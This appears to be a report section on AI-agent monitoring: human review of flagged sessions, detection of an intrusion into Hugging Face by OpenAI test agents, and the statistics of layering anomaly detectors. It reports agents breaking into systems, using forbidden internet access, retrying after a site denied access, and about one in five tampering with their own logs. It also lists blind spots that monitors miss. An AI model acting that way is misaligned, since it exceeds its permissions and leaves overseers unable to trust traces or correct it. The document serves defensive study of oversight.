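### The work of reviewing alarms

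In 2026 Snowflake, a cloud data platform company, published the results of a human review of 610 agent sessions that its detector had flagged in the company's internal data. The detector reconstructs the sequence of an agent's actions from the trace and looks for dangerous activity, mainly users who misuse agents for cyberattacks.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as dangerous | 21 | 3.4% |
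| Possibly dangerous | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

The reviewers examined 29 sessions for each confirmed case, which would take more than 14 hours at half an hour per session. Even if all 28 unresolved sessions turned out to be dangerous, the confirmed share would be only 8 per cent.

Snowflake's detector flags activity it classifies as dangerous, whether or not it is rare, so these figures show the burden of review but not the precision of anomaly detection. An anomaly detector might not flag a common kind of security test that Snowflake's detector flags, and it might flag sessions that are unusual but harmless. Snowflake also warns against treating the figures as the detector's accuracy in production, because the reviewers saw only sessions selected by the detector and used a conservative standard.

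Most of the authorised sessions involved work that looks like an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. They are similar to the benign triggers that fill the queues of security operations centres. Snowflake found that the mechanics of an action and the model's confidence were "poor substitutes for context". Reviewers had to find out who had set the objective and whether the activity stayed within what that person was allowed to do.

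A separate post by Snowflake suggests that the detector can do some of this work if it has the same information. In one trial, the company's professional security testers ran about 6,000 sessions. The detector first found risky activity by every tester, but raised no alerts after considering what they had permission to test. In another trial, it analysed about 12,000 sessions from ordinary engineers and flagged three people. One of the three cases was real. An agent had ended a process for everyone in a shared workspace.

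The detector now processes about 18,000 sessions a day inside the company and flags fewer than 0.2 per cent of them, or at most about 36, which a small team could review. However, Snowflake does not report the detector's recall, so it is unclear how much it misses. Information about permissions could also help a malicious insider avoid detection, since an attack by an authorised security tester might look like part of the job.

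### How Hugging Face noticed an intrusion by AI agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to its anomaly-detection pipeline, which uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security data. The company recognised the intrusion because several signals fitted together. This is good evidence that anomaly detection can reveal a new kind of attack, though the company does not say how many false alarms the pipeline normally raises.

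The published dates show only roughly how long detection took. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the delay was at most about five days. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

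While investigating the attack, Hugging Face tried to use commercial language models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models' safety guardrails, which are their primary detectors, blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. These false alarms hindered the investigation, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

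OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The technical report by OpenAI and a timeline by Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, give the later signals:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reported a sweep of network ports | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
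| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after an internal service failed | Responders found that the service was compromised and took it offline |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems | An investigation began, and staff started to revoke credentials |
| 20 July | Hugging Face said that it had already revoked the credentials OpenAI was asking about | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion and began to contain them |

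OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the intrusion nine days after they first compromised Hugging Face, and more than three weeks after the port-sweep alarm. Its own monitoring started the investigation, but it made the connection through a conversation with Hugging Face. According to Willison, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI.

The response to the alarm on 27 June shows how useful context can also mislead. Port sweeps are expected in a test of hacking skills, so the responders had a plausible explanation for the alarm. Security analysts dismiss alarms every day for similar reasons, usually correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the same point in its headline.

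OpenAI was not running its automatic review system on these tests. It later ran the system on records from the incident, and CyberScoop reports that the system would have flagged them. Flagging sessions already known to be harmful is a weak test because it does not show how many harmless sessions the system would flag at the same settings. That number matters more under OpenAI's new rules, which require an alert to staff within 30 minutes and an automatic pause if the problem remains unresolved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company now pays closer attention to the agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions.

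### The Australian Medicare portal

Much less is known about an OpenAI agent that gained access to the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Indian Express reports that the agent was tasked with compiling public data on medical spending and tried another way when the site refused it access. The newspaper describes the disclosure as part of a series that began on 23 September 2026, but does not say which signal revealed the access or how long after the event it did so. It is also unclear whether OpenAI noticed at the time or found the case while searching old records. That search covers 50 petabytes of data and reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day.

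Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a second attempt after a refusal should have counted as a warning sign. A rule based on this sign would be more specific than a general anomaly score and would give the reviewer a reason for the alarm. But harmless agents often retry after an error, so the rule would have to distinguish denied permission from a broken link or a busy server. A developer could measure the rule's false positive rate on past sessions before relying on it.

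Arora also listed behaviour that monitors are likely to miss, including slow attempts that never look dramatic, coordination between agents, the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose, and agents editing their own activity logs. He said that about one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with their records. If an agent can delete a refused request from its trace, no detector that reads the trace will find the request. In their experiments on agents' files, Chen and colleagues assumed that the monitoring software ran under a separate account that the agent could not write to. Developers who rely on traces need the same separation.

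## What the cases share: when a second layer helps and what it costs

The table below compares the six cases, with one typical detector or pair of detectors for each.

| Case | What the detector watches | What defines normal | Arrangement | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | Order of a program's system calls | Earlier runs of the same program | Usually in parallel with a signature detector | Some trace of every attack on a mail program | Intruders who use a stolen account (expected, not tested) |
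| Altered images | Activations at each layer of a classifier | Unaltered, labelled images | The detector can reject an image that the classifier has labelled | Most attacks that ignored the detector | Probably many attacks designed to evade it |
| Language-model conversations | Text and activations | Safe conversations | In parallel, with the scores added | 70% of jailbreaks, against 46% for the guard model alone | More than 90% of insecure code and tool deception |
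| Mechanisms inside a model | Activations, or the effect of changing the weights | Trusted cases | Tested alone | Planted backdoors and faulty arithmetic | A faulty rule about city populations in Llama |
| Requests across accounts | Groups of related requests | A low total of suspicion scores in each group | In series, after a monitor that scores each request | 66% of simulated attacks, against 55% for the standard monitor | Attacks in which no single request looks suspicious |
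| Agent sessions | Changes to the agent's own files | Earlier runs of the same kind of work | Tested alone | 20 of 55 attacks, with 7 of 60 harmless runs flagged | The other 35 attacks |

Many of the missed attacks looked ordinary in whatever the detector measured. The table gives little evidence of how much a second layer adds, because only the rows on conversations and on requests across accounts compare a primary detector with and without a second layer.

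In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the two anomaly scores together caught about one in nine of the unfamiliar failures that the guard model missed. They caught nearly half of the missed jailbreaks, but fewer than one in a hundred of the missed cases of insecure code. In the simulated cyberattacks, grouping related requests caught about a quarter of the attacks that the standard monitor missed.

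### The attacks that the primary detector misses

The chance that an attack gets past both detectors is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{primary misses}) \times P(\text{anomaly detector misses}\mid\text{primary misses})$$

The last factor is the anomaly detector's miss rate on the attacks that the primary detector missed, which may be very different from its overall miss rate. Multiplying the two detectors' overall miss rates gives the correct share of attacks that both miss only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one detector does not change the chance that the other misses.

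Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, express the difference as a covariance. Let *θ<sub>A</sub>*(*x*) be the probability that detector *A* misses a particular attack *x*, and let *Q<sub>A</sub>* be the average of this probability over all attacks, weighted by how often each occurs. If the two detectors' misses are independent for any one specific attack, then

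$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \mathrm{cov}\big(\theta_A(x),\theta_B(x)\big)$$

The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other, and negative if each detector tends to catch what the other misses.

Suppose half of all attacks are plainly worded and half are in code. A guard model misses 10 per cent of the plain attacks and 50 per cent of the coded ones, or 30 per cent overall. The developer can add one of two detectors, with these invented miss rates:

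| Second detector | Plain attacks missed | Coded attacks missed | Overall miss rate | Missed by both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another guard model | 10% | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Anomaly detector | 60% | 10% | 35% | 5.5% |

The anomaly detector is worse by itself, but as a second layer behind a guard model it leaves fewer than half as many attacks undetected as a second guard model does. Multiplying the detectors' overall miss rates would have favoured the wrong pair, because it predicts that two guard models miss 9 per cent of attacks and the mixed pair misses 10.5 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the two best detectors need not make the best pair.

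Attackers also choose which kinds of attack to send. If they all switched to code, the two guard models would both miss 25 per cent of attacks, while the mixed pair would miss 5 per cent. If they all switched to plain wording, the guard models would both miss 1 per cent and the mixed pair would miss 6 per cent.

The developer can calculate an upper limit on the joint miss rate without assuming independence. Within each type of attack, the share that both detectors miss cannot exceed the share that the better one misses. In this example, the mixed pair therefore misses at most 10 per cent of attacks, whereas the two guard models could miss as many as 30 per cent.

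Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each layer to be strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. Choosing layers this way requires results for each type of attack, so they criticise tests that report only an average.

Anomaly detectors should catch some unfamiliar attacks that guard models miss, but they should not add this benefit when an attacker disguises harm as ordinary work. The benefit also shrinks if the two systems share components, for example when the anomaly detector uses the guard model's activations.

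### Separately built systems make the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped to make components independent by having different people build each one. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran every program on the same million test cases.

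The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same subtle mistakes, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

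In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They tested 48 programs, written in three languages by agents from five systems. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the agents confused the circle through three points with the smallest circle that contains them.

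Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in a trio could usually outvote it. A vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30 per cent. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than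 multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

Language models also share errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

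These agreement rates do not translate directly to detectors, because a detector has only one way to miss an attack, so two detectors that both miss it always give the same wrong answer. The more relevant measure is how often they miss the same attacks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It found that the errors of three language models forecasting the same events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that five guard models trained on the same data gave such similar scores that combining them did not help.

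The Colombian law study also shows why it matters how models are combined. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Two detectors in parallel avoid this problem because either can raise an alarm on its own.

### Measuring the overlap

A guard model from another company may share training data, a base model or safety tests with the developer's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, therefore argues that developers should measure independence instead of inferring it from company names. Ghanem proposes a ratio for a model that writes code and another that checks it. The equivalent for two detectors is

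$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{both miss})}{P(\text{primary misses})\,P(\text{anomaly detector misses})}$$

Independent detectors would give a value of 1, and a lower value means that the detectors complement each other. In the invented example, *ρ* is about 1.4 for the two guard models and 0.5 for the mixed pair. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each kind of flaw and again whenever a model changes, but has not yet tried it in an experiment.

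The main practical difficulty is finding enough attacks that the primary detector misses. If testers have only ten and the anomaly detector catches five, its true recall on such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent. A correlation between average results, like the one Johnston and colleagues reported, cannot replace testing on these attacks.

### A million requests a day

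An invented example shows how much the overlap matters in practice. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and the primary detector stops 90 of them. An anomaly detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent checks the remaining requests and raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. This ignores the primary detector's own false alarms.

Suppose the primary detector stops 90 of 100 attacks, and the anomaly detector would flag 50 if it were run on all 100. If the two detectors' misses are independent, the anomaly detector flags about five of the ten attacks that got through. It might instead flag 49 of the 90 that the primary detector already stops and only one of the other ten. Its overall recall is 50 per cent in both cases, but in the first it catches about five times as many of the attacks that the primary detector misses.

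The service can then add a triage step that filters the alarms before a person reads them. Suppose this step keeps 90 per cent of the real alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones.

| | Attacks caught | Total alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags five of the ten | 5 | 1,005 | 0.5% |
| Flags one of the ten | 1 | 1,001 | 0.1% |
| Flags five, then triage | 4.5 | 24.5 | 18% |
| Flags one, then triage | 0.9 | 20.9 | 4% |

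At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing 1,005 alarms takes about 168 hours, or a full working day for 21 analysts. After triage, the reviews take about four hours. As in Axelsson's example, most alarms are false because attacks are so rare.

The triage step has to recognise attacks that the guard model missed, so its recall on ordinary attacks may again be misleading. If the triage step is a language model with weaknesses similar to the guard model's, it might keep only 30 per cent of these attacks instead of 90. The service would then catch 1.5 attacks a day instead of 4.5, with almost the same number of alarms to review.

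Human reviewers also dismiss some real attacks. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated analysts who wrongly dismiss one real alarm in ten. As the share of alarms they reviewed rose from 12 to 100 per cent, the false positive rate fell from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent, but recall also fell, from 97.1 to 88.5 per cent. The fall in recall depends on the assumption that the system acts automatically on any alarm nobody reviews. If unreviewed alarms wait in a queue instead, more review should stop more attacks.

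A fair comparison must also include lowering the primary detector's threshold, as with Feng and colleagues' guard model. If lowering the threshold caught six of the ten remaining attacks with the same 1,000 extra false alarms, the service would do better without the anomaly detector.

### When an alarm is worth its cost

An alarm is worth raising if the probability of an attack, multiplied by the harm that the response would prevent, exceeds the cost of the alarm:

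$$p\,H > C$$

If an alarm costs $10 and would prevent $5,000 of harm in a real attack, *p* must be above 0.2 per cent. Aljumaily and colleagues separate the cost of handling every alarm from the cost of wrongly interfering with a harmless user. With *R* for handling and *F* for interference, the rule becomes

$$p\,H > R+(1-p)\,F$$

If *H* is $5,000, *R* is $10 and *F* is $5 for the earlier service with a million requests, the detector that flags five of the ten attacks prevents $25,000 of harm a day and costs about $15,000. The detector that flags only one prevents $5,000 of harm for the same cost, so the service would be better off without it. With automatic triage at ten cents per alarm, the weaker detector would produce a net gain of about $4,100 a day and the stronger one about $22,000.

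Even when the total is positive, a higher threshold may be better, because the lowest-scoring alarms may cost more than the harm they prevent. Suppose the 500 highest-scoring of the 1,005 alarms include four of the attacks, and the other 505 include one. Those 505 alarms prevent $5,000 of harm and cost about $7,600. Raising the threshold to exclude them would increase the daily gain from about $10,000 to $12,500, although one more attack would get through.

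Aljumaily and colleagues also give a formula for the best threshold, on the assumption that harmless and harmful scores follow bell curves of equal width:

$$\tau^{*}=\frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_1-\mu_0}\,\ln\frac{c_{\text{false}}\,(1-b)}{c_{\text{miss}}\,b}$$

Here *μ*<sub>0</sub> and *μ*<sub>1</sub> are the average scores of harmless and harmful cases, *σ* is the standard deviation of each group, *b* is the base rate, and the two *c* terms are the costs of a false alarm and a missed attack. Suppose the averages are 0 and 4, *σ* is 1, one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. The best threshold is then about 3.15, which catches 80 per cent of attacks.

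However, the operator has to know *μ*<sub>1</sub>, the average score of attacks. If new attacks are less unusual than expected and score 3 on average, the same threshold catches only 44 per cent of them. Nobody can measure this average for attacks that have not happened yet, so the formula is least reliable for the attacks that an anomaly detector is meant to catch. It may be more practical to set the threshold so that it produces about as many alarms as the service can handle.

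### Blocking, delaying, reviewing and logging

The cost rule applies separately to each possible response. For each one, the next table gives an invented cost per alarm and the harm the response would have to prevent per real attack to break even.

| Response | Cost per alarm | Break-even at 0.5% precision | Break-even at 18% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a log entry | $0.01 | $2 | $0.05 |
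| Delay the request briefly | $0.50 | $100 | $3 |
| Ask a person to review it | $10 | $2,010 | $54 |
| Block it | $20 | $4,020 | $109 |

Logging an alarm is worthwhile even when the probability of a real problem is very low, but it prevents no harm until someone uses the log. It is useful mainly because an alarm too weak to justify action on its own may become important when the system connects it with others.

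A delay prevents harm only if something useful happens during it, such as a check by a larger model. Delays suit actions that are hard to undo but not urgent, such as deleting a database. For a chat reply, a few seconds may be acceptable but an hour usually isn't.

A human reviewer can ask what the user was trying to do, which is information both detectors may lack. But if the request goes ahead in the meantime, the review can prevent only later harm.

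Blocking takes effect immediately and may prevent all the harm, but a false alarm completely stops a harmless user. Blocking is therefore justified only when an attack is highly likely or the potential harm is very serious.

Ghanem suggests deciding how much to automate based on the consequences of an error, whether the action can be undone, how urgent it is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the evidence. Under these criteria, a system may automatically block a suspicious source if the block soon expires. It may disconnect an important machine without approval only if the operator has tested a way to restore it. A person decides whether to retrain a detector on newly collected data.

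A service can combine these responses by logging every moderately unusual request, delaying the more suspicious ones for an automatic check, and sending only those that remain suspicious to a human reviewer. Each successive step receives fewer cases, and those cases are more likely to be attacks.

### Who bears the false alarms

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 false alarms on a million requests, and users of a rare language send 1 per cent of the requests but receive half of the false alarms. Their false positive rate is 5 per cent, compared with about 0.05 per cent for everyone else. If the service blocks every flagged request, a user from this group who sends 20 requests in a day has a 64 per cent chance of being blocked at least once, assuming the errors are independent. For other users, the chance is about 1 per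 cent.

The difference can be even larger in practice, as with the harmless Swahili conversations in MOOD. People with unusual jobs face the same problem, as Snowflake found with authorised security work.

The operator's accounts may not show these costs, because a wrongful block mostly takes up the user's time, while human review takes up paid staff time. An operator who counts only its own expenses will therefore block too readily. Repeated false alarms for the same user also do more damage than the same number spread over many people, because a user who can never rely on a service may stop using it.

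The cost rule gives a reason to treat these users differently from others with the same anomaly score. The rule depends on the probability of an attack, and a high score that comes only from writing in Swahili is weak evidence of one. Estimating the probability separately for each language would remove many false alarms and make the remaining alarms more useful. But if the operator only raises the threshold for Swahili, attackers can switch to Swahili, so the operator should first check that the guard model catches harmful content in Swahili.
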